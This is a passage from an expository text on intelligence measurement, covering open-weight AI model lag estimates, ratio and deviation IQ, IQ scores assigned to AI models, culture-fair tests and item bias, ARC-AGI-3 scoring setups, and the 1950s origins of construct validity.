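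The latest estimates disagree for similar reasons. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses the general index that Artificial Analysis keeps for comparisons over time, and finds when a closed model first reached the score of the best open one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. As of December 3, the lag was 93 days, or about three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October, found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The two estimates differ in date and model as well as subject (Barry's leading open model was GLM-5.3), so they are weaker evidence that the test matters than the results from CAISI and AISI, which each kept the model the same. Still, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, compared with an average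 of four months on its general index earlier in the year.

Raschka's number also depends on the day it is calculated, because the method counts back from the current date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grew to 93 over the next 29 days although neither model's score had changed.

The result for a country's best open model can differ from the result for the country as a whole. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, so among open models China led by about three months. Brigham averaged over thousands of men from the larger countries, whereas a single company's release can change a country's rank in this comparison.

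A security team that wants to know how soon attackers will have today's best capabilities should use the cyber estimates rather than a general index, which would mislead it. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, within weeks of the headline about America's lost lead. But a developer can also lower a model's cyber score deliberately. Moonshot limited the ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), so the model's score on such tests may understate what the company could have built.

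## From mental age to deviation IQ

The army psychologists gave the average white recruit a mental age of 13, meaning he did about as well as the average 13-year-old. Being a year behind in mental age matters more for a child of five than for one of twelve, so in 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age. Terman multiplied this ratio by 100 to get the IQ.

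A five-year-old with a mental age of 6 has an IQ of 6/5 × 100, or 120, and so does a ten-year-old with a mental age of 12. The first is one year ahead and the second is two, but both have gained 1.2 years of mental age per year of life. Their equal IQs don't justify treating them as equally bright, because mental age doesn't keep rising with actual age, and the gaps between children don't widen in exact proportion to their age.

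### Where the ratio goes wrong

Average scores stop rising somewhere in the teens, so an adult's ratio IQ falls with age even if performance stays the same. Someone who performs like the average 16-year-old has a ratio IQ of 100 at 16, 50 at 32 and 25 at 64. Terman avoided this by dividing every adult's mental age by 16. He and Maud Merrill lowered the divisor to 15 in their 1937 revision of the Stanford-Binet. The choice of divisor changes every adult's score. The white recruits' average mental age of 13.08 becomes an IQ of 82 with a divisor of 16, and 87 with a divisor of 15. It becomes 100 only if the divisor is the recruits' own average, as Lippmann's point about the average adult implies it should be.

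The other fault affects children. At any age, the standard deviation of ratio IQs is the standard deviation of mental ages divided by that age, times 100. The figures Terman and Merrill published for their 1937 test vary a lot from age to age. The last two columns below assume that IQs at each age average 100 and follow a bell curve.

| Age | Standard deviation of IQ (Form L) | Share scoring 120 or more | IQ two standard deviations above average |
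|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.2 | 8% | 128 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 5% | 125 |
| 10 | 16.5 | 11% | 133 |
| 12 | 20.0 | 16% | 140 |

An IQ of 120 is less unusual at age ten than at five, and about three times as common at twelve as at six. The standard deviation of mental age was 0.75 years at six and 2.4 years at twelve, so it more than tripled while age doubled. In IQ points, the standard deviations were 12.5 and 20. Chance is a poor explanation for this 7.5-point difference, because Terman and Merrill tested about 200 children at each of these two ages, which gives standard errors of about 0.6 and 1.0 points.

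This could harm children at the bottom of the scale. A school that put every child with an IQ below 70 in a special class would have placed about 1 in 120 six-year-olds and 1 in 15 twelve-year-olds there. A child who stayed in the top 2% would have seemed to gain 15 points between those ages.

### Wechsler's remedy

David Wechsler was chief psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, where many of his patients were adults, for whom mental age made little sense. In his 1939 test he dropped it and compared each person with others of about the same age:

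IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the number of standard deviations the person's score is above or below the average for their age group. Psychologists call the result a deviation IQ. The 100 and the 15 are conventions that keep the new scores similar to the old ones. With 15, half of each age group scores between about 90 and 110. The Stanford-Binet adopted the same method in 1960 but multiplied z by 16, so a person three standard deviations above average had an IQ of 148 on that test, compared with 145 on a test that used 15.

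A six-year-old with a mental age of 7.5 and a twelve-year-old with a mental age of 15 both have a ratio IQ of 125. On the 1937 figures, the standard deviation is 12.5 points at age six and 20 at age twelve, so the six-year-old is 2 standard deviations above average and the twelve-year-old is 1.25. The 1960 Stanford-Binet method turns these into IQs of 132 and 120, and Wechsler's formula into 130 and 119. Under either method, a school programme that admits children at 130 would accept the six-year-old but not the twelve-year-old.

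Deviation IQ fixed both faults. A score of 130 is about equally rare at every age, and adults can be scored without anyone having to decide when mental growth stops. But a score depends on who is in the norm group. Wechsler's was white and mostly from New York, and any norm group goes out of date if later generations answer more questions correctly.

### What a rank leaves out

Because deviation IQ is scored within age groups, a child who scores 100 at both six and twelve has learned an enormous amount that the scores don't show. Losses in old age disappear too. The 69-year-olds in Der and Deary's Glasgow study averaged 11 fewer right answers on the reasoning test than the 30-year-olds, but the two averages would both become an IQ of 100. Scoring by age helps a doctor tell whether a patient is doing badly for their age, but it is much less useful for telling whether the patient can still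 manage their own money.

The bell curve also comes from the test makers. Wechsler's formula alone would keep the shape of the original scores, but test makers now usually convert ranks into points on a bell curve. Suppose that half the norm group gets fewer than 20 questions right, 84% fewer than 24, and 97.7% fewer than 32. On a bell curve these ranks correspond to z values of 0, 1 and 2, so 20, 24 and 32 right answers become IQs of 100, 115 and 130. Going from 100 to 115 takes four more right answers, while going from 115 to 130 takes eight. Because the conversion creates the bell curve, nobody can use the scores to show that intelligence naturally follows one. The scores also still lack a unit, as Binet's did, so nobody can use them to show that the two 15-point steps are equal amounts of intelligence.

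In 1963 the American psychologist Robert Glaser drew a distinction that makes the loss clearer. A norm-referenced score, such as IQ, shows how a person ranks against others. A criterion-referenced score shows whether the person can do a specified thing, such as type 60 words a minute or read a bus timetable. If everyone improves equally, their criterion-referenced scores rise but their ranks stay the same.

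Mental age was norm-referenced too, since it depended on what the average child could do. Still, a mental age of eight gave a teacher some idea of the tasks a child could manage, although two children could reach it by passing different tasks. To get the same idea from an IQ of 115, the reader also has to know the child's age and what children of that age can do.

The problem with criterion-referenced scores is that somebody has to decide which tasks matter and how well examinees must do them. People often decide this by looking at how many examinees would pass, which makes the standard depend on a norm group again. Some decisions also require a ranking, such as when a college has 50 places and 500 applicants.

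### How an AI model gets an IQ

Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks a model gets right, which is closer to a criterion-referenced score than to a deviation IQ. Some people convert such results to IQs anyway, because readers think they know what an IQ means. Jaš (2025), for example, maps models' scores onto the bell curve of human IQs so that readers can compare the models directly with people.

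The best-known IQ scores for AI models come from Tracking AI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott. It gives models an online test from the Norwegian branch of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2%. The test has 35 puzzles, each a pattern with one figure missing, and people get 25 minutes. Because the puzzles are public and models may have seen them in training, Lott also uses a second set that he keeps offline. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the offline set, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026).

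By late September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 151 on the public set. A Chinese news report, 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), says that both solved all 35 puzzles in seven runs in a row. It also gives enough detail to work out most of the conversion: 6 right answers score 64, 34 score 148, and 35 score 151. Best of AI's *AIs ranked by IQ; AI passes 100 IQ for first time* (2024), a summary of an early post by Lott, adds that 13 right answers score 85. All four points fit

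IQ = 46 + 3 × right answers

The line gives odd results at both ends. Blind guessing produces about six right answers, which the line converts to an IQ of 64, higher than about 8 people in 1,000. At the top, Mensa never reports more than 145 to a person, but Tracking AI extends the scale. On a bell curve, about 1 person in 3,000 scores 151 or higher and about 1 in 1,500 scores 148 or higher, so a single puzzle halves or doubles the supposed rarity. Checking this against real people would take a huge sample, since even 3,000 people would include only about one who scored that high. Since 151 is the maximum, the test can't show which of the two models is better.

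The offline score of 136 raises a different problem, because a deviation IQ has to be based on the results of people who took the same items. When OpenAI's o3 came out in 2025, CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* complained that Tracking AI gave no margins of error and didn't explain how it converted scores. o3 had scored 136 on the public puzzles and 116 offline. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of several GPT-5.6 versions that tied for first on the offline set, has a smaller gap, with 145 on the public puzzles and 136 offline. Contamination could explain both gaps, but so could offline puzzles that are harder than the conversion allows for. Without results from people on the offline set, it's hard to tell which.

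Another site, AI IQ, bases its scores on AI benchmarks instead of a human test. As VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* explains, its founder, Ryan Shea, converts results on 12 ordinary benchmarks into IQs using "hand-calibrated difficulty curves". The site then averages these IQs across four groups of benchmarks (abstract, mathematical, programming and academic). In May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored about 136, the same IQ that o3 and GPT-5.6 got on two other sets of tasks. o3's score corresponds to 30 right answers out of 35, while GPT-5.5's depends on where Shea drew the curves.

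Averaging the scores also doesn't produce a correct IQ, even if every curve is right. If people's scores on four tests correlate at 0.5 with one another, their averages have a standard deviation of about 12 instead of 15, because few people do equally well on all four. Someone who averages 136 is then about 3 standard deviations above the mean and should have an IQ of about 146. Wechsler's tests avoid this error by comparing a person's total with other people's totals. To do the same, AI IQ would need a group of people who had taken all 12 benchmarks.

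Shea's site is useful because it puts more than 50 models on one scale and plots them against cost. Thibaut Mélen, a technology commentator quoted by VentureBeat, found progress much easier to follow this way than in a giant table. But an ordinary index from 0 to 100 would serve the same purpose without implying anything about people.

### What a human percentile means for a model

CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* says the model scored higher than "99.96% of all human beings". If this means only that 99.96% of people would solve fewer of these 35 puzzles, it may be roughly right.

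Readers usually infer more than that from the percentile, and they would be justified if the examinee were a person. Mental tests correlate positively across the population, so people who do very well on such puzzles tend to have large vocabularies and do well at school. The percentile is informative about a new examinee because that person resembles the people in the norm group. A model doesn't belong to that group, so researchers would have to establish these correlations again for models.

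Early chatbots show how badly the inference can fail. In 2023 a psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of Wechsler's adult test. It reached the maximum on two of the subtests, as Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered* recounts, and its verbal IQ came to 155. Yet 网易 notes that it couldn't give the first name of the father of Sebastian's children. A year later, ChatGPT-4 scored 85 on the Mensa puzzles. If verbal and puzzle scores correlate at 0.6 among people, those with a verbal IQ of 155 average 133 on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 12. Only about 1 in 30,000 of them would score 85 or lower. (The two results come from different versions of ChatGPT, but the later one was presumably the stronger.)

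A model's score also depends on how the test is presented. Lott first gave the models verbal descriptions of the puzzles, whereas the norm group had seen pictures. In 2025 OpenAI's o1 Pro scored 122 from the descriptions and 86 from the pictures, a difference of 12 puzzles. Those scores correspond to the 93rd and 18th percentiles among humans. People also had a time limit, and CryptoSlate pointed out that models face no comparable limit on processing speed.

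The comparison has become less strained since then. GPT-6 Astra got its perfect score from the pictures. The later puzzles, which people find hardest, are also hard for models. Nearly every model solves the first ten, but only two solved number 33 and five solved the last one. This suggests that the test ranks models sensibly, but a high score doesn't predict everything in a model that it predicts in a person. One critic quoted by VentureBeat objected that GPT-5.5, with an estimated IQ of 136, still failed half of ClockBench, a test of reading clock faces.

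The number of right answers shows the models' progress without these difficulties. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 in March 2024 and o1 got 25 that September. Two years later the best models got all 35. An employer deciding whether to give a model some of its accountants' work may still want to compare the model with humans, but it would learn more by giving the model and the accountants the same accounts to check.

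## The search for a test free of culture

The Mensa puzzles used to give AI models IQ scores contain no words. Psychologists had wanted puzzles like these since the army tests, hoping that a test without language or schooling would measure only ability. Army Beta had been a rushed attempt at such a test.

### Raven's matrices and Cattell's culture-free test

The British psychologist John Raven published the Progressive Matrices in 1938. He had been testing families for a study of mental disability, and wanted something easier to give in people's homes than the Stanford-Binet. The standard version has 60 items. Each is a pattern with a piece missing and six or eight pieces to choose from. This item, made up for illustration, works like the harder ones:

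| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | ○ | □□ | △△△ |
| Middle | □□□ | △ | ○○ |
| Bottom | △△ | ○○○ | ? |

Every complete row has one cell of circles, one of squares and one of triangles, and its cells hold one, two and three figures in some order. The bottom row lacks a cell of squares and a cell with a single figure, so the answer is one square. Someone who notices only the shapes might pick three squares, and someone who notices only the numbers might pick one circle. Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell found in 1990 that a handful of such rules covers nearly all the items in the hardest version of Raven's test, and that the best solvers were better than others at keeping several rules in mind at once.

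Solving the item takes no vocabulary, but the examinee has to know to read the rows as sequences, treat shape and number as separate features, and expect exactly one option to be right.

In 1940 Raymond Cattell (no relation to James McKeen Cattell) published what he called a culture-free intelligence test. Three years later he separated fluid from crystallized ability. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) describes fluid ability as performance that depends very little on prior knowledge, such as solving a new kind of problem, and crystallized ability as performance that depends heavily on it, such as vocabulary. A truly culture-free test would measure only fluid ability.

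By 1961 Cattell was publishing his test as the Culture Fair Intelligence Test, the title that *The Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence* lists. "Culture-fair" implies that the items draw on experience that everyone has had to about the same degree, which is a more modest claim than the one implied by "culture-free", that upbringing makes no difference to the score. Someone still has to check the more modest claim for each group.

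### The Davis-Eells Games

Allison Davis and Kenneth Eells, at the University of Chicago, thought the main problem was middle-class content. In 1951 Eells, Davis and their colleagues reported how schoolchildren of different backgrounds had answered individual items from standard tests. One item asked which word didn't belong: cello, harp, drum, violin, guitar. About 85% of children from high-status homes chose the drum, compared with 45% from low-status homes. (In 1972 the psychologist Robert Williams made the same point in reverse with a vocabulary test based on Black American slang. Black participants averaged 87 out of 100 and white participants 51.)

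The Davis-Eells Games, published soon afterwards, used cartoons of everyday problems instead. The examiner read the questions aloud, so children didn't need to read. One item shows a man with a bump on his head. Children choose between two stories about how he got it and a third answer, that the picture doesn't show how.

Coleman and Ward (1955), in *A comparison of Davis-Eells and Kuhlmann-Finch scores of children*, gave the Games and an ordinary group intelligence test to 194 children from high-status homes and 200 from low-status homes in three cities. They found no support for the claim that the Games were fairer. With groups this large, the margin of error for a gap between averages is about 0.2 standard deviations (twice √(1/194 + 1/200)). Terman had found a gap of about one standard deviation between social groups, so Coleman and Ward would have detected the reduction if the Games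 had removed most of a gap that large.

Davis and Eells had assumed that rich and poor children hardly differ in average innate ability. Coleman and Ward questioned this, but their results can't settle it. A gap that survives a change in the test's content could come from innate differences, or from poor food, crowded schools or anything else that affects how children learn to reason. The assumption was also a problem because it meant counting every gap as a fault in the test, even when poverty had produced a real difference in ability.

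The Games also predicted school results less well than ordinary tests did. This is what one would expect, since schoolwork uses the very skills that Davis and Eells had removed. Suppose reasoning and vocabulary each correlate at 0.5 with school marks, and at 0.4 with each other. A test that adds the two together correlates with marks at

(0.5 + 0.5) / √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.4) = 0.60

A test of reasoning alone correlates with marks at 0.50, so switching to it cuts the share of the variation in marks that the test predicts from 36% to 25%. A school that switches can predict less accurately who will struggle with next year's lessons, even if the new test is fairer.

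Group differences also persisted on Raven's. In the American studies that Arthur Jensen reviewed in 1980, the average scores of Black and white examinees differed by about one standard deviation, roughly as much as on verbal tests. The wording of verbal tests was therefore probably not the main source of the gap, but the comparison doesn't establish what was.

### Abstract figures are a learned format

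All these tests were based on the hope that simple shapes, such as circles, would be equally familiar in every culture. Robert Serpell tested this idea in 1979 by asking children in Zambia and England to copy patterns in different materials. The English children did better with pencil and paper. The Zambian children did better with wire, which many of them used to make toys, and the two groups did about equally well with clay. If Serpell had used only pencil and paper, the English children would have seemed better at copying patterns in general.

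This was a copying task, not a reasoning test, so it doesn't show how large any advantage on Raven's would be. It does show that people can differ in their familiarity with drawn figures. Scores on Raven's also rose steeply over the twentieth century, which would be hard to explain if the test were unaffected by changes in how people live.

### Looking for bias one item at a time

Test makers gradually gave up on removing culture from their tests and started checking each item for bias. They needed a better check than comparing pass rates, because the 40-point gap on the cello item could mean either that poorer children had never seen a cello or that they would have done worse on any item of this difficulty.

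The solution is to compare people from different groups who have the same total score. If their chances of answering an item correctly still differ, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF), which is a failure of measurement invariance in a single item.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups take a test. Group A has 20 low scorers and 80 high scorers, and group B has 80 low scorers and 20 high scorers. The table gives the percentage who answered each of two items correctly:

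| | Low scorers, A | Low scorers, B | High scorers, A | High scorers, B | All of A | All of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 30 | 30 | 80 | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| Item 2 | 50 | 35 | 75 | 60 | 70 | 40 |

Both items have an overall gap of 30 points. On item 1, the whole gap comes from group A having more high scorers. On item 2, people from group B do 15 points worse than people from group A with similar totals, so only item 2 shows DIF.

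Test makers usually express DIF as a ratio of odds. Among low scorers, the odds of answering item 2 correctly are 50:50 in group A and 35:65 in group B, a ratio of 1.86. Among high scorers, the ratio is 2.0. The standard method, named after Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel, combines these into a weighted average of 1.92. The Educational Testing Service, which produces the GRE, treats a ratio of about 1.9 as large if the sample is big enough to rule out chance. In the item response formula, with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing, item 2 is 0.65 units (ln 1.92) harder for group B.

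Reviewers then have to decide whether the difference is unfair. A geometry question may favour pupils whose school taught more geometry, but a mathematics exam may still be right to include it.

The method also misses bias that affects every item equally. If every matrix puzzle is equally harder for people who have never seen one, their totals will be too low by a similar amount, and no single item will stand out. Terman's item check had the same weakness. Looking for DIF can improve a test, but it can't establish that the test as a whole is fair.

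### When a nonverbal test is still the better choice

A psychologist assessing a child who arrived in the country last month will learn almost nothing from a vocabulary test in the local language. A matrix test may also underrate the child, but probably by much less. Nonverbal tests are therefore useful in practice even if they aren't free of culture.

Matrices capture much of what longer tests measure. Among 176 adults, scores on a ten-minute matrix test with no language correlated at 0.89 with scores on a seven-part Wechsler test. But this comparison only works for people who understand the Wechsler test, so it leaves out those who most need an alternative. For them, a high matrix score is better evidence of ability than a low score is of its absence. Difficult matrices are hard to solve by luck, but a low score could come from lower ability, an unfamiliar format or misunderstanding the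 mimed instructions.

### ARC-AGI and knowledge that everyone shares

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet set out to build a similar test for machines. A developer can raise a model's score on almost any fixed skill by adding training data, so Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system picks up a new skill. Each task in his benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after a change. The solver works out the rule behind the change and applies it to a new grid. The task resembles a Raven's item, except that the solver has to produce the answer rather than choose it from a list.

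Chollet limited the tasks to what psychologists call core knowledge, which people are thought to have with or without schooling. It includes the ideas that objects persist and move as wholes, that shapes can be symmetrical or contain one another, and that some things act with a goal.

ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that the designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what each move does and what counts as winning.

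Core knowledge may be universal, but the games' format probably isn't. The games have levels and an undo button, and at least one gives players three lives. The players were members of the public at a testing centre in San Francisco, where almost everyone has seen a video game. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation could include it if at least two finished. So the often-repeated figure that humans can solve 100% of the games means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

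The scoring is also harsher than it looks. For each level a model completes, its score is

(human moves / model's moves)²

with a cap slightly above 100%. The human figure comes from a middling performer among the people who finished that level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. A model that won every level with twice as many moves would score 25%. Later levels also count for more: in a five-level game, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

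At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.5%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.4%. A model would score 0.5% if it matched the human baseline on the first level of about one game in thirteen and failed everything else. The scores were therefore low mainly because the models failed almost everything past the easiest levels, rather than because of the squared formula.

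ARC-AGI least resembles Cattell's test in what remains once learning is removed. Cattell hoped to find fluid ability, but a language model without its training is a set of random numbers, with no ability to measure. ARC-AGI can only restrict its tasks to knowledge that the solver should already have, and infants may pick up ideas about objects and gravity more readily than a system trained mostly on text. The foundation argues that perception wasn't what held models back. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness (software that manages a model's memory and tools) that researchers had built for such games. But in another game it scored 0% with and without the harness, so the argument holds for some games at most.

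Models also learned the older ARC format, much faster than populations got used to matrices. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated the digits in the grid into ARC's colours, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that a developer can have a model invent new tasks of this kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation therefore deliberately made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

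### Which setup is the fair test?

In the standard setup, every model gets the same short prompt and minimal interface, and carries forward only the notes it writes down. In July 2026 OpenAI objected that this handicapped its models. According to the blog Noqta, a model could see which move it had made but not the hypothesis behind it. The setup also deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew past roughly 175,000 characters.

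OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 38.3% by turning on two settings from its ordinary developer service. One keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and the other condenses a long history instead of cutting it off. With both on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the standard setup, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

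The foundation has since published results both ways. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the rest:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the adapted scores to the software. The best evidence is that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its 62.7% on the standard setup at maximum effort. Constantin also objects to the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol got that score on the standard setup.

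That objection is right, but the headline is overstated, because both the model and the software setup made a large difference. With the standard setup, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score by 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. Changing the setup for Astra added another 37 points. Sol reached only 38.3% in OpenAI's July test, even though it retained its reasoning and the games were easier than the hidden ones.

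The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people. The San Francisco players remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, and the standard setup takes much of that memory away from a model whose reasoning is hidden. Identical conditions aren't enough to make a test fair, since Army Alpha still put people who took it in a second language at a disadvantage. The two settings also contain no hints about the games, unlike Schema, a harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. It reached 99% on the public games with Claude models, partly by using a second model to rerun the games that had gone badly and keeping the better score.

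The standard setup is more useful for comparing different companies' models. Each company uses a different adapter, so an adapted score reflects both the model and the company's software, and adapted scores are now too close to the ceiling to separate the models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 2.5 points on the adapted setup and by 20.5 on the standard one. The choice of setup can also change which model leads. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard setup with 81.2%. A buyer who will use a model with its company's software might still prefer the adapted score.

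Neither setup can show whether the skill carries over to other work. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but thinks the key question is how robust the ability is outside tasks with checkable answers. The foundation's report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the games as the first major change of format since 2019. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will target the invention of new ideas. A claim about progress "on ARC-AGI" needs to give the version number as well as the setup, because the name will have covered static puzzles, games and invention between 2019 and 2027.

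## How construct validity was invented in the 1950s

Raymond Cattell called his test culture-free, and Davis and Eells thought theirs was fairer to poor children than ordinary tests. In 1950 psychologists had no agreed way to check such claims. Most took a test's validity to mean its correlation with a criterion, an outcome that people already accepted as what the test should measure or predict. This definition works well when the tester cares about the outcome itself. An air force that wants to know who will pass pilot training can test the applicants and then see who passes.

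No later outcome shows directly how intelligent or anxious a person is. A psychologist can check an anxiety test against psychiatrists' ratings of their patients, but the ratings are fallible too, and checking them would require a better criterion, which would itself need checking. People may also come to trust a test more than the criterion that first justified it. Binet's scale won acceptance because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. But Cronbach and Meehl (1955) pointed out in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that by then, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would believe the IQ and look for what had misled the teachers.

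### The 1954 recommendations

In 1950 the American Psychological Association set up a committee under Lee Cronbach to decide what a publisher should find out about a test before selling it. Its *Technical Recommendations* of 1954 distinguished four kinds of validity:

- **Predictive:** the score correlates with a criterion measured later. An employer may not care whether workers can arrange blocks, as long as a block test predicts their work.
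- **Concurrent:** the score correlates with a criterion measured at about the same time, as when a multiple-choice spelling test replaces dictation.
- **Content:** the items are a fair sample of a defined set of tasks, such as the words a class was supposed to learn.
- **Construct:** the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of an attribute that no criterion or set of tasks fully defines.

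Paul Meehl and R. C. Challman first worked out construct validity, a new kind of validity, while considering projective tests such as Rorschach's inkblots. In these tests, a psychologist infers a patient's personality from what the patient sees in an ambiguous picture, and no single behaviour would show whether the inference was right.

### Cronbach and Meehl's network

Cronbach and Meehl thought that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other things. They called this set of laws a nomological network. Some of the laws can link one construct to another, but at least some must involve things people can observe.

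Temperature is their clearest example. People first judged it by touch. A column of mercury doesn't look like a measure of hotness, but it rises as things feel warmer, different observers read it alike, and samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading. By the time physicists worked out a theory that explained these regularities, people trusted the thermometer more than touch.

Cronbach and Meehl imagined a psychological test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Someone who only wants to predict sweating needs no theory. But once the test's author claims it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead. In their example, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with another anxiety questionnaire, but hardly at all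 with social class or career aims. A measure of ambition should have correlated with class and career aims, so the critic's explanation looks much weaker.

Whether a high correlation is good news depends on the theory. Intelligence grows during childhood, but an item that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect, because it would leave almost no room for differences between children of the same age. Coaching can count for or against a test too. If it improves both test scores and schoolwork, the test may still be measuring intellectual ability. If it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure. (The same check applies to an AI model whose developer has trained it on problems like those in a benchmark.)

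Evidence of this kind rarely shows exactly how much of a test's variance reflects the construct, but it can set limits. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variance reflects something other than creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with success on a laboratory problem that requires inventiveness, a tentative minimum for creativity's share is 0.60², or 36%. The share therefore lies between 36% and 84%.

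One real example is a scale from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, that psychologists had built to pick out patients diagnosed as psychopathic. In Minnesota, hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher on it than other hunters. Professional actors, teenagers who later dropped out of school, and nurses whom supervisors described as unafraid of mental patients also scored high. No sensible criterion covers all these groups, yet Cronbach and Meehl thought that any clinician who knew the scale would have guessed the results. That is some evidence for a common trait, but a network loose enough to cover both careless hunters and actors could probably have fitted quite different results too.

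### When a prediction fails

A failed prediction can mean that the test doesn't measure the construct, that the theory is wrong, or that the experiment was badly designed. Suppose paranoid patients don't give the inkblot responses that psychoanalytic theory predicts. This result doesn't show whether the theory is wrong or the responses don't measure the construct.

Cronbach and Meehl let researchers keep the test and change the theory if they tested the revised theory on fresh data, normally before publishing it. Until the test and theory agree, nobody should base final decisions about people on the scores. The requirement for fresh data would have constrained Spearman, who could explain away a failed tetrad by saying that two of the tests were too alike. It doesn't limit how often a researcher may revise the theory.

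A bigger difficulty was that psychology had few laws to build a network from. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology's formulations were "crude" and "half-explicit". They also saw that if one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean assaulting people and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. The theory described well what strong evidence would look like, but a test publisher could still collect a few favorable correlations and claim construct validity.

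### Traits and methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned part of the idea of construct validity into a procedure. Two tests can correlate because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates may have rated children they liked as both courteous and honest.

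To separate traits from methods, a researcher has to measure several traits by several methods. Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should agree less (discriminant validity).

One of Campbell and Fiske's examples uses subtests of memory, comprehension and vocabulary. Each skill had a version with social content and one with abstract content. The social memory test, for instance, asked for names and faces. If the skills are the traits and the two kinds of content are the methods, the correlations in bold are those between two tests of the same skill:

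| | Social memory | Social comprehension | Social vocabulary | Abstract memory | Abstract comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social comprehension | 0.30 | | | | |
| Social vocabulary | 0.23 | 0.31 | | | |
| Abstract memory | **0.31** | 0.31 | 0.35 | | |
| Abstract comprehension | 0.29 | **0.48** | 0.35 | 0.38 | |
| Abstract vocabulary | 0.30 | 0.40 | **0.47** | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Campbell and Fiske would check four things:

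1. The bold correlations should be clearly above zero. They are, though none is high.
2. Each should exceed the correlations that either of its two tests has with a different skill in the other kind of content. Comprehension passes, since 0.48 beats 0.29, 0.35, 0.31 and 0.40, and so does vocabulary. Memory fails, because abstract memory correlates at 0.35 with social vocabulary and only 0.31 with social memory.
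3. Each should also exceed the correlations between different skills with the same content. Memory and vocabulary fail, and comprehension only ties. The three abstract tests correlate with one another at 0.48 on average, compared with 0.42 for the bold figures.
4. The skills should be related in the same pattern whatever the content. They aren't: memory and vocabulary are the least related pair in social content (0.23) and the most related in abstract content (0.58).

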